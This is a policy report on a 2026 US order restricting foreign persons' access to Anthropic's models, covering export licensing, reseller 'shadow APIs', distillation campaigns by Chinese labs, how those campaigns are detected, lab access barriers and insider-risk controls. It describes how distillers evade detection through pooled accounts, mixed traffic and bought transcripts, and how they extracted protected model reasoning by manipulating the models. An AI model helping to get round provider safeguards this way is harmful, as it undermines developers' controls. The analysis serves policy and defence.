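|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Name, job, right to work | Usually, from hiring records | Not named, but liable if it knowingly helps to break the order |
| Software vendor | Work email, perhaps an internet address | No | Same as the insurer |
| Cloud platform | Only the vendor's account | No | Same as the insurer |
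| Model developer | At most the vendor's account | No | Must obtain the licence |

Lutnick addressed the June 12 letter to Anthropic alone, so only Anthropic needed a licence. But the EAR also forbid anyone to help with a violation or proceed with a transaction they know involves one. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee's indirect use of the model through another program could also be a deemed export. Mayer Brown notes that if BIS extends its reasoning, any company offering AI products in the cloud could face the same treatment as Anthropic. All of this depends on the disputed premise that a model's reply is an export.

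The developer therefore has the least information about users, even though its legal duty is the clearest. The insurer, whose duty is only secondary, has that information. The companies could narrow this gap by attaching a yes-or-no mark to each request, showing whether the employee may use the model. The insurer would record each employee's permission in its login system, and the vendor and the cloud platform would forward the mark to the developer.

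Having vendors mark which users are permitted would be technically simple, but every vendor would have to change its product, and the developer would have to trust a company with which it has no contract. A dishonest vendor could mark everyone as permitted. Developers would probably accept the marks only if the government first said who was liable for false ones. The June 26 letter avoided the problem for Mythos 5 by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

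Large cloud companies sell models from several developers through a catalogue, and often handle the customer's contract and bill. A developer can withdraw a model from every catalogue at once, but if it wants to exclude only some users, each platform has to screen customers using its own records. Some customers instead use aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, warns that third-party aggregators automatically obscure information about the user.

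### Agents acting for someone else

An automated agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task, often with nobody watching. It has no nationality, so a rule about foreign persons has to apply to someone who sets it up or uses it. Suppose a software firm's agent reviews the day's code every night. An American manager set it up, it runs under the company's credentials, and a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads its report in the morning.

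Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, the engineer's nationality matters most, because a release happens when a foreign person receives controlled technology. If the report contains such technology, the manager's citizenship does not prevent a release. If using the model is itself the export, as Lutnick assumed in his letter, it is less clear whose nationality matters. The engineer may never have sent the model a request, and the agent would have run that night even if the engineer had not read the report.

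The person can be still harder to identify when one agent passes its work to another, or when an agent serves a whole department. To comply, a firm would have to record who started each task and control who can open the results. It would also have to check which model the agent uses, since many agents switch automatically when their default model is busy or unavailable. An agent that normally uses an unrestricted model could send a request to a restricted one without anyone choosing it.

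### What lawyers told business customers

In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to start by listing every direct and indirect integration that could call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including sales platforms, coding tools and test systems. Searching for "Mythos" would not be enough, because Fable was a separate name for the same underlying model and software often refers to models by aliases. The firm also advised companies to look for settings that automatically adopt a developer's newest model.

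The next step was to work out which employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models through those connections, and whether any were foreign nationals. The firm then advised companies to disable the connections or reroute them to another model. Rerouting needs its own review, because a company may have promised its customers a particular model or way of handling data. For example, a hospital that had tested one model on its patient records could not safely switch to another immediately.

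Greenberg Traurig also recommended recording when access to a suspended model stopped and which model replaced it, and asking vendors whether they might still be sending requests to the suspended model. These records would help a company show that it had acted promptly, but not that every vendor had told the truth.

Anthropic's complete shutdown in June spared customers most of this work. Under a selective ban, a bank with 200 software suppliers would have had to ask each one which models it used, then check which of its foreign staff used the affected software. Smaller firms would probably have found it cheaper to stop using the model altogether.

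### Pooled accounts and "shadow" APIs

An unauthorised reseller gathers many accounts, places one website or API in front of them, and spreads its customers' requests across the pool. The developer sees the accounts but not the people paying the reseller. So even if the developer checks an account holder thoroughly, it learns nothing about the dozens of other people who may be sharing the account.

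Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these services, which they call shadow APIs, in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They define a shadow API as a third-party service that sells indirect access to proprietary models, bypasses regional restrictions and does not disclose where its access comes from. The definition excludes documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 92 used a language-model API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same addresses, which brought the total to 17 services in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by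 the time of writing.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services that each claimed to offer the same eight models. For each of the 24 combinations of service and model, they sent questions whose answers tend to differ between models and compared the replies with a reference collection. Eleven combinations (45.83 per cent) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more gave replies unusually far from the official model's. In a trial on servers whose models the team knew, the method was right 96 per cent of the time.

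Some customers evidently did not get what they paid for. Two of the three services answered requests for GPT-5 with something that resembled GLM-4, a much smaller Chinese model. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the shadow services.

Even so, most of these services probably gave their customers access to American models, which is what matters for a ban on foreign users. Of the 24 combinations, 18 were for American models and six were for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Fifteen of the 18 matched either the advertised model or another from the same American developer, and only three matched a different company's model. These matches aren't proof, because the method also identified the replies with poor medical scores as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

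Resale can also hide from users which model they are using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance. If Anthropic is right, this customer reached an American model without trying to, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

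### The distillation campaigns

The largest known users of pooled accounts are companies that train their own models on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, divided very unevenly among the three laboratories it accused. In September, it reported much higher figures for later campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
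| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

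The figures show no sign that exposing the first three laboratories discouraged the practice, though they cover different periods and Anthropic may simply have become better at finding this traffic. Anthropic says the campaigns mostly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Several also tried to extract its private reasoning (the working it produces before its final answer), which is especially useful for training.

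Other American developers report similar problems. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort, which began by early July, to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary interactions, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

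DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations of distillation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government has rejected more general accusations. In April, its embassy called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*). In September, the Commerce Ministry said the accusations by US agencies had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

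Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission and fraud. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

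The advisory from the three US agencies supports Anthropic's account and names six Chinese companies, but some of its dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The error is a reason not to treat the advisory's details as settled, though it does not refute the main charge.

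Showing how much distillation contributed to a finished model is harder still. When US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Sending a model millions of questions shows an intention to learn from it, but the company sending them may also have made real advances of its own.

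American law may not clearly forbid the practice either. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether the statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage covered it. Providers therefore rely mainly on their terms of service, which let them close accounts but do little to stop a company in Shanghai from opening more.

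### Detecting campaigns by behaviour

A provider cannot find these campaigns just by looking for accounts that send unusually many requests, because the published totals work out to surprisingly low averages per account per day.

| Activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million in a day | 860 |
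| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | 300,000 in ten days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |

The first row combines the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) with the dates in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The other rows use Anthropic's September figures. Real use surely varied around these averages, but a programmer using a coding agent can easily send more than 26 requests a day.

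Providers therefore compare accounts with one another, as Anthropic did when it traced DeepSeek's campaign. Suppose 500 accounts under different names each send 26 requests a day, so that none stands out alone. If they share eight payment cards, start and stop at the same minute, and send variations of one prompt, they probably belong to one operation. Anthropic also looks for huge numbers of similar prompts focused on one ability useful for training.

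The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that carry more traffic than one person could produce. They also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them.

These methods work best against large, repetitive campaigns. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and, after releasing a new model, saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But closing accounts often interrupts a campaign only briefly. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

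Resellers can make detection harder by mixing a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic described one network that did this while running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

A laboratory can also avoid contact with the provider by buying other people's conversations with its models. According to Anthropic, some resellers save their customers' exchanges without telling them and sell the transcripts, and the Chinese company SenseTime trained on such transcripts. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect these conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. A provider looking at its own traffic would see only a customer asking for help with code.

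Innocent customers' requests can also look like part of a campaign. The insurer's software vendor sends the same instructions thousands of times a day, each time with a different claim attached. Thirty students may submit nearly identical prompts at the same time because their teacher has just set an exercise. A provider that closed accounts on the basis of one such sign would wrongly close many of them. Anthropic says its systems can require an identity check when they detect possible resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check.

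The US agencies also suggest that providers subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work well against a real campaign, since the operators might not notice for weeks. But if the provider wrongly suspected the insurer's vendor, the insurer would receive worse summaries of real claims without warning. An open refusal is safer for customers, although a distiller would then know that the provider has noticed.

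Some protections require no judgement about the user. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A model's safeguards can protect it from people of every nationality, but those people may just switch to another model.

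None of these methods detects nationality. They would flag an American start-up distilling Claude through 500 accounts just as they would a Chinese one, but would probably miss a Chinese student using a reseller for homework. Behavioural detection is therefore a poor way to enforce a ban on foreigners, though it works better against distillation.

### When a similar model is free to download

People who can't get past a block often have a legal substitute. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and people without suitable hardware can rent access from a hosting company. Lohn estimated in April that Chinese models tended to be about half a year behind the leading American models, and Just Security puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months.

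If that gap holds, an effective block delays a foreign user by roughly six or seven months. The delay starts again with each new American model, so the user stays behind but is never without a capable model for long. For a student or an accountant, the difference may hardly matter. CEPA (2026) argues that Chinese models with fewer safeguards will probably match Fable within months, and that US export controls can't restrict them.

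A six-month delay could still be valuable in cybersecurity. If American defenders get a powerful model first, they can look for flaws in important software and fix them before attackers have an equivalent tool. However, Lohn warns that many organisations install patches slowly, and that attackers can study a published patch to learn what the flaw was. The advantage depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies update their systems.

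Blocking access might also slow Chinese developers and so widen the gap. Anthropic says much of their apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. If so, stopping distillation would slow them more than turning away ordinary foreign customers would. Computing power also matters. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. No published measurement separates the effect of distillation from that of computing power, so nobody knows how many months a perfect block would add to the gap.

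Zhipu's progress suggests that restricting one model may not be enough. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by late September, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had kept the Mythos models from the general public and says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor. Zhipu apparently came close to matching them anyway, about half a year after the first Mythos model appeared, through its own research and whatever it learned from less protected American models.

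Blocking also makes some attacks harder to detect. When someone uses Claude for an attack, Anthropic may notice, stop the activity and use what it learns to improve its safeguards, as it says it did in the cases it published in September. It also shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. If the same person downloads a Chinese model, no provider sees the requests. A block is therefore easiest to justify in the first months after release, for a model with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has. Once people can download a comparable model, excluding foreigners mostly moves their use to where American companies can't observe it.

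## Licences and access controls for foreign staff inside a lab

A lab knows far more about its staff than about its customers. It has checked every employee's right to work and issued their laptops, and it can record which files they open. Deciding what each foreign employee may see is harder, as is keeping restricted work from someone who sits beside the people doing it.

Firms that handle export-controlled technology use a technology control plan, a set of written procedures that specify who may access the technology and under what conditions. Just Security lists six elements that BIS looks for in a plan. The right-hand column gives examples of how each might apply at an AI lab.

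| Element | Possible form at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior executive signs the plan and can stop a project that breaks it |
| Physical security | Badge-controlled rooms for teams that handle the weights |
| Information security | Permissions on source code, weights and unreleased models |
| Personnel screening | A check of each person's status, with more for sensitive roles |
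| Training | Staff learn that a conversation can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | Regular tests of whether real permissions match the plan |

### Matching people to technology

The lab starts by classifying what it has. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character code that identifies the item. Any other item subject to the EAR is classified as EAR99 and seldom needs a licence. A company can classify its own items or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to do it, but BIS took an average of 201 days to answer such requests in fiscal 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. A model could be out of date by the time the lab received an answer.

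BIS currently enforces no listed control on model weights, which are a lab's most valuable asset. But listed controls may apply to other items at the lab, such as chip designs, some encryption code and certain tools for breaking into computers. BIS can also impose a licence requirement immediately by sending an is-informed letter, however the lab has classified the item.

Next, the lab identifies the foreign persons among the employees who would work with a listed item, and finds each one's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The lab needs a licence for an employee only if it would need one to send the same item to that country. The table compares an ordinary listed technology, which BIS controls for China but not for close allies, with a model under a letter like the one of June 12.

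| Employee | Listed technology | Model under a June-style letter |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No licence | No licence |
| German citizen on a US work visa | No licence | Licence |
| Chinese-born permanent resident of Canada on a US work visa | No licence, because the rule treats the person as Canadian | Licence |
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Licence | Licence |

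Even when the list requires a licence, the lab may be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Strategic Trade Authorization covers many listed items for nationals of close allies. Technology and Software under Restriction covers less sensitive technology for a wider group of countries if the recipient gives written assurances. According to Just Security, Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, although more of the elite AI researchers trained abroad come from China than from anywhere else. A narrow exception for encryption technology applies to most foreign employees of American companies, including Chinese employees, but it would not cover a chip design or a model.

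BIS has sometimes let foreign staff work with tightly controlled technology without a licence. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced computing and chipmaking technology to China but exempted releases to people inside the United States. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) explains that American companies could therefore share this technology with Chinese employees without applying for a licence. BIS officials said the benefit of foreign talent outweighed the risk that those employees would unlawfully pass the technology to China. The Defense, State and Energy Departments cleared the decision. The June 2026 order to Anthropic rested on the opposite judgement and applied it to every nationality.

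### Applying for a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow one person per application, and BIS sends back any that names more. A lab with 400 foreign employees under a June-style order would have to prepare 400 separate files. Each contains:

- copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit, all still valid
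- a letter that identifies the technology by its list code, the exact place where the employee will receive it, the form it will take and what the employee will do with it
- a résumé with place of birth, every citizenship, education, jobs, research and military service, and an explanation for any gap
- the company's technology control plan

BIS asks for a precise description of the work and gives "for research purposes" as an example of an insufficient answer. A lab would have to write, for example, that the employee will tune the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips, and then define the scope of that technology. This requirement works for a factory engineer who will spend three years on one production line, but poorly for an AI researcher, whose project may change before the licence arrives.

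BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The company normally has to report once a year on the employee's immigration and job status, and the employee has to confirm the limits in writing. The licence stops being valid if the visa or work permit lapses. If the employee receives a green card, the reporting ends because the person no longer needs a licence, even though their knowledge, contacts and loyalties have not changed.

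The company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS decides on the licence application. If the employee already has access, the company has to cut it off before applying. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian maker of equipment for producing hard disks, paid BIS $115,000 to settle charges that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee at its own plant. Intevac had realised it needed a licence and applied for one, but the employee kept access while the application was pending.

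### How many people get licences, and how long they wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has compiled separate statistics on deemed-export licences, including a set for 2018 to 2022. But its annual reports to Congress count all licences together, from aircraft parts to source code, so their totals are only a rough guide to what a lab would face. The figures below come from those reports, the Inspector General's audit and congressional testimony that Shepardson reported for Reuters.

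| Period | Applications counted | Number decided | Approved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 to 2022 | Exports to China | 24,048 | 74 per cent | – |
| Fiscal 2022 | Any involving China | – | 69.9 per cent | About 77 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | All countries | 37,943 | 85 per cent | 38 days |
| Calendar 2025 | All countries | About 30,500 | – | 62 days |

In fiscal 2023 BIS denied 2 per cent of licence applications and returned 13 per cent without a decision. High approval rates can mislead, though, because firms mostly don't apply when they expect a refusal, since applying is slow and expensive, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The statistics therefore omit cases such as a lab quietly moving a Chinese researcher to another team instead of seeking a licence.

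Waiting times for licences have grown. The average in fiscal 2025 was 62 days, 24 days longer than in fiscal 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* calls that average about the same as in 2024 and well within the statutory benchmark of 90 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Some applications take much longer. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years, and 56 per cent of the companies the council surveyed said similar ones used to take one to three months. The council represents American firms that do business in China and want faster licences, and its complaints cover goods as well as staff, but BIS's own averages also show longer waits.

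Official figures by nationality are sparse and old. In fiscal 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licences for China, more than for any other country, and about 310 of them (40 per cent) were for deemed exports. GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit by Congress's watchdog, reports that the United States issued about 1.05 million visas for specialist high-technology jobs to people from 13 countries of concern in fiscal 2004 to 2009. Over the same period, Commerce licensed releases of technology to about 3,200 people from those countries, or roughly one for every 330 visas.

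Most of those visa holders probably never needed a licence, because their work involved nothing on the list. But GAO also warned that some employers might not know about the requirement. Meanwhile, Commerce went from screening 54,000 overseas visa applications for possible unlicensed releases in fiscal 2001 to screening 150 in fiscal 2009.

Even at its average speed, the licensing system would be slow for a lab. If Anthropic had applied for licences on the night the June order arrived and waited the average 62 days, its foreign staff would have regained access to Fable 5 in mid-August. If 500 employees had each needed a separate application, Anthropic alone would have added about 1.6 per cent to BIS's yearly caseload, and applications from the other large labs would have followed.

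### Controlled information on demand

In most industries, controlled technology is kept in drawings, manuals and source files, which a company can lock while recording who opens them. But an AI model can produce controlled information that the lab never stored and may not know the model can produce. An earlier Just Security article argues that frontier models can probably generate information covered by both the military and the civilian export rules, such as missile-guidance code and radar schematics. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that by August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all disclosed that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology.

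Suppose a French engineer on a work visa is testing whether an unreleased model will help a user make a dangerous pathogen. If the model complies, it shows her the correct steps, and she has received controlled technology that nobody else in the company had seen. A log of file access would show nothing unusual, because she opened no restricted file.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. They expect these logs to deter misuse, help the lab find violations, and provide the evidence for a voluntary disclosure to the government. They add that most employees will never need to generate controlled information.

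Logging has limits too. A log shows a release only after it has happened. It also collects dangerous answers in one place, so reviewers need permission to read them and the log becomes worth stealing. Finding a controlled answer among the millions of ordinary ones that agents and engineers generate each day in practice requires another model to sort them. A filter could hold back suspicious answers before they are released, but the people who test a model's dangerous abilities have to work with the filters off.

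Barring an employee from the newest model also makes their other work harder, which locking away technical drawings never did. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so an engineer without the newest model has to do the same job with an older, less capable agent than their colleagues use. Some jobs become impossible, such as debugging the new model's behaviour, which requires seeing what it does. Anthropic's foreign staff were in this position for two weeks in June, until Lutnick's second letter exempted them for Mythos 5.

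A lab could reduce this disruption by restricting particular uses instead of the whole model. The French engineer could keep using the coding agent, with its filters on, and lose access only to the biology tests. That works if the legal risk comes from individual answers, but not if any access to the model needs a licence, which was the assumption in the June letter.

### How a lab separates people from models

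Labs can combine several technical barriers, and each has typical gaps.

| Barrier | How it works | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | Membership of a group, such as "weights" or "biology testing", decides what an account can open | People change jobs and keep their old permissions, or use a shared account |
| Separate environment | Restricted projects have their own code store, computers and logins | Staff copy results into ordinary documents to discuss them |
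| Restricted weight storage | The weights stay encrypted, and approved programs can run the model but people can't download it | An approved program can write out a copy, and a few administrators can change the rules |
| Model gateway | All requests to unreleased models pass through one checkpoint that verifies permission and keeps a log | An agent with wider permissions fetches the answer for someone who lacks them |

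Role-based permissions are the cheapest barrier, and a lab needs them anyway to protect its secrets. To enforce a nationality rule, the lab adds one condition to each group. For example, an employee can join the "biology testing" group only if the job requires it and the export-control office has recorded that the person needs no licence or already has one. The permissions system needs only a yes or no from that office, not the employee's citizenship, so most managers don't see this sensitive personal data.

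The barriers work best for weights, because few people need to handle the files directly, and worst for ideas, which can leak through routine work. For example, an engineer might submit an improvement to a secret training method for code review, and the software might automatically assign a reviewer who is on a work visa. Letting that reviewer read the change could be a release. A tester might paste a striking answer from a restricted model into a chat channel with 900 members. An internal assistant that can search all company documents might summarise a restricted one for an employee who could not have opened it.

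A lab can fix these cases by limiting who may review which code, who may join which channel and what the assistant may search, but it has no similar remedy for conversation. Two researchers who share an office will talk about a problem they are both stuck on, and neither can easily tell when general knowledge becomes controlled technology. If one member of an eight-person team lacks permission, the others have to leave that person out of meetings or watch what they say in every meeting.

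A lab also cannot take back what its staff already know. The June order barred foreign researchers from Fable, presumably including some who had helped build it. Cutting off their accounts stopped them from using the model, but they still knew how the company had trained it.

If a lab discovers that an employee's access permissions were too broad for six months, it has not necessarily committed a violation, because BIS does not treat potential access as a release. Logs showing that the employee never opened the files would be strong evidence that no release took place, evidence that a lab without logs could not offer.

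Companies have operated under technology control plans for decades, but there is little evidence of how well the plans prevent leaks. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that BIS relied partly on companies to track foreign nationals' access to advanced chip technology, but had no programme to assess whether the companies' controls were effective. BIS answered that companies limit access, vet employees and use non-disclosure agreements, and that the threat of enforcement gives them a reason to do so. The inspectors replied that BIS could not be certain without assessments, and BIS agreed to do more outreach.

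### The stricter rules for weapons

The rules discussed so far cover civilian technology with military uses. ITAR, the State Department's rules for military items, restrict "technical data", which includes the information required to design, produce, operate or repair defence articles, according to GAO's *Enforcement Agencies Should Better Leverage Information to Target Efforts Involving U.S. Universities* (2022). An AI lab may own no such data, but its model may be able to produce some. Just Security notes that a lab can't always know in advance which set of rules will apply to a model's answer.

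The difference between the EAR and ITAR matters most for Chinese staff. Under the EAR, a lab can apply for a licence for a Chinese employee and has a reasonable chance of getting it. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. It also counts former citizenships, so a Canadian engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago may also be refused. If technical data reaches a national of a country under this policy, the company must notify the State Department immediately, whereas disclosing an EAR violation is generally voluntary.

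Section 126.18 of ITAR loosens the rules on employees' nationality, but an American lab can't use it for a Chinese researcher in San Francisco. It covers only foreign companies and organisations that the State Department has already approved as recipients, and their employees of other nationalities. An approved British defence contractor could use it for an Indian engineer in Bristol, for example. The section provides that nationality alone does not bar someone from defence articles or technical data. It permits certain transfers to employees if the host government has cleared them, or if the company has screened them for "substantive contacts" with listed countries, much like the EAR's exception for foreign offices.

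Khawam and Schnabel therefore treat section 126.18 as a model for judging people by their contacts and conduct, but propose a blunter restriction for Chinese nationals. Labs may have to exclude them from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, including some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while leaving their general access to models in place. This would confine the exclusion to a few teams, but it would not remove the risk entirely, because a model can produce technical data without anyone trying to obtain it. For example, an employee who reads samples of flagged conversations to improve a safety filter may come across a working design.

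### The law against refusing to hire foreigners

A lab that hired only US citizens to avoid most of this work would probably break the law. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. The section allows such discrimination where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it.

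The exception rarely helps an employer that cites the EAR, because the EAR exempt permanent residents and use section 1324b's definition of other "protected individuals". A company therefore has no export-control reason to turn away a refugee or a green-card holder. A job advertisement that says "US citizens only, because of export controls" misstates the rules.

The Justice Department found that General Motors had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. GM wanted the passports for its export-control checks, which it had combined with the federal check on the right to work. But green-card holders need no deemed-export licence, so the passports were unnecessary, and some permanent residents who were entitled to work had no valid one. In April 2023 GM agreed to pay $365,000 and to separate the two processes.

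The case against SpaceX was larger and ended without a ruling. In August 2023 the Justice Department accused the company of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, and refusing to consider them, between 2018 and 2022. SpaceX had said in job advertisements and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. According to the department, only one of the more than 10,000 people hired in that period had disclosed when applying that they had asylum. SpaceX denied discriminating and sued in Texas, arguing that the administrative judges who would hear the case held office unconstitutionally. A federal judge halted the proceedings in November 2023, and in February 2025, under the new administration, the department moved to drop the case permanently.

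No court therefore decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. The department's retreat suggests it may now be less eager to bring such cases, but the statute has not changed. Rejected applicants can still file their own complaints, and a later administration can resume enforcement.

Export-control law and anti-discrimination law push a cautious employer in opposite directions. Between 2004 and 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unlicensed access by foreign nationals, by GAO's count. The average was roughly $164,000, less than half of what GM paid for asking to see passports. BIS has imposed far larger fines for shipments, including $95 million on the chip-software company Cadence in 2025, and in June Lutnick also threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. A lab's lawyers may well fear BIS more than the Justice Department, though past fines in staff cases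 alone would not justify that.

People on work visas have less protection. Section 1324b's ban on discrimination by citizenship status does not cover them, so a lab can generally decline to hire them because they would need a licence. Choosing among visa holders is riskier. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin. The Supreme Court has distinguished national origin from citizenship since 1973, but a citizenship rule can still be unlawful if it is a pretext for national-origin discrimination. A lab that passes over a Chinese citizen because BIS would take months to decide on a licence has a defence based on citizenship, but it has no such defence if it also passes over a naturalised American born in Shanghai, who needs no licence.

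The ITAR complicate screening because they require an employer to consider a foreign person's former citizenships. The safest procedure is probably to decide which jobs involve controlled technology before looking at any applicant, then ask every finalist for those jobs whether they are a US person under the export rules, and ask about particular countries only if they say no.

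## Insider-risk programmes and whether nationality predicts theft

A lab that follows the export rules knows which of its foreign employees need a licence for which technology, but not which employees, foreign or American, might steal something. To guard against theft or sabotage by its own staff, it also needs an insider-risk programme, which combines vetting, access limits and monitoring. Most of these controls work the same way regardless of nationality, so the case for also barring foreigners depends on how much further that would reduce the risk.

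### The parts of a programme

Specialists often describe a lab's security using five levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing an employee, blackmailing one, and placing a spy among the job applicants. The five levels rank defences by the strongest attacker they could stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues advised labs to keep the weights on a few closely guarded systems and to reduce the number of people who can reach them.

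The SL5 Task Force has since written a standard for the top level. According to Just Security, it proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that become stricter as an employee's access grows.

Vetting before hiring mainly stops impostors, by confirming that applicants are who they claim to be and did the work on their résumés. In a securities filing quoted by Constantin, Anthropic said it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. A ban on foreigners is little use against such applicants, because they can pretend to be American. North Korean workers have used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. Christina Chapman kept their company laptops running in her Arizona home, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Meeting new employees in person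 and checking their documents would prevent much of this fraud. But vetting can't detect a recruit who is honest when hired and decides to steal later.

Least-privilege access means that employees can open only what their jobs require. An engineer on the billing system who decides to steal the weights therefore cannot reach them. The control does not stop people whose jobs require the weights, but it reduces the number of people who need to be monitored.

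Two-person approval covers that smaller group. An administrator who wants to copy the weights out of secure storage needs a second authorised person to confirm the request. This stops a lone thief, or an outsider who has stolen one administrator's password. Suppose a lab has 20 administrators, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt (an invented figure). The chance that at least one is corrupt is about 2 per cent, while the chance that at least two are is about 0.02 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because a foreign service that knew about the rule would try to recruit two people, and busy colleagues sometimes approve requests without reading them.

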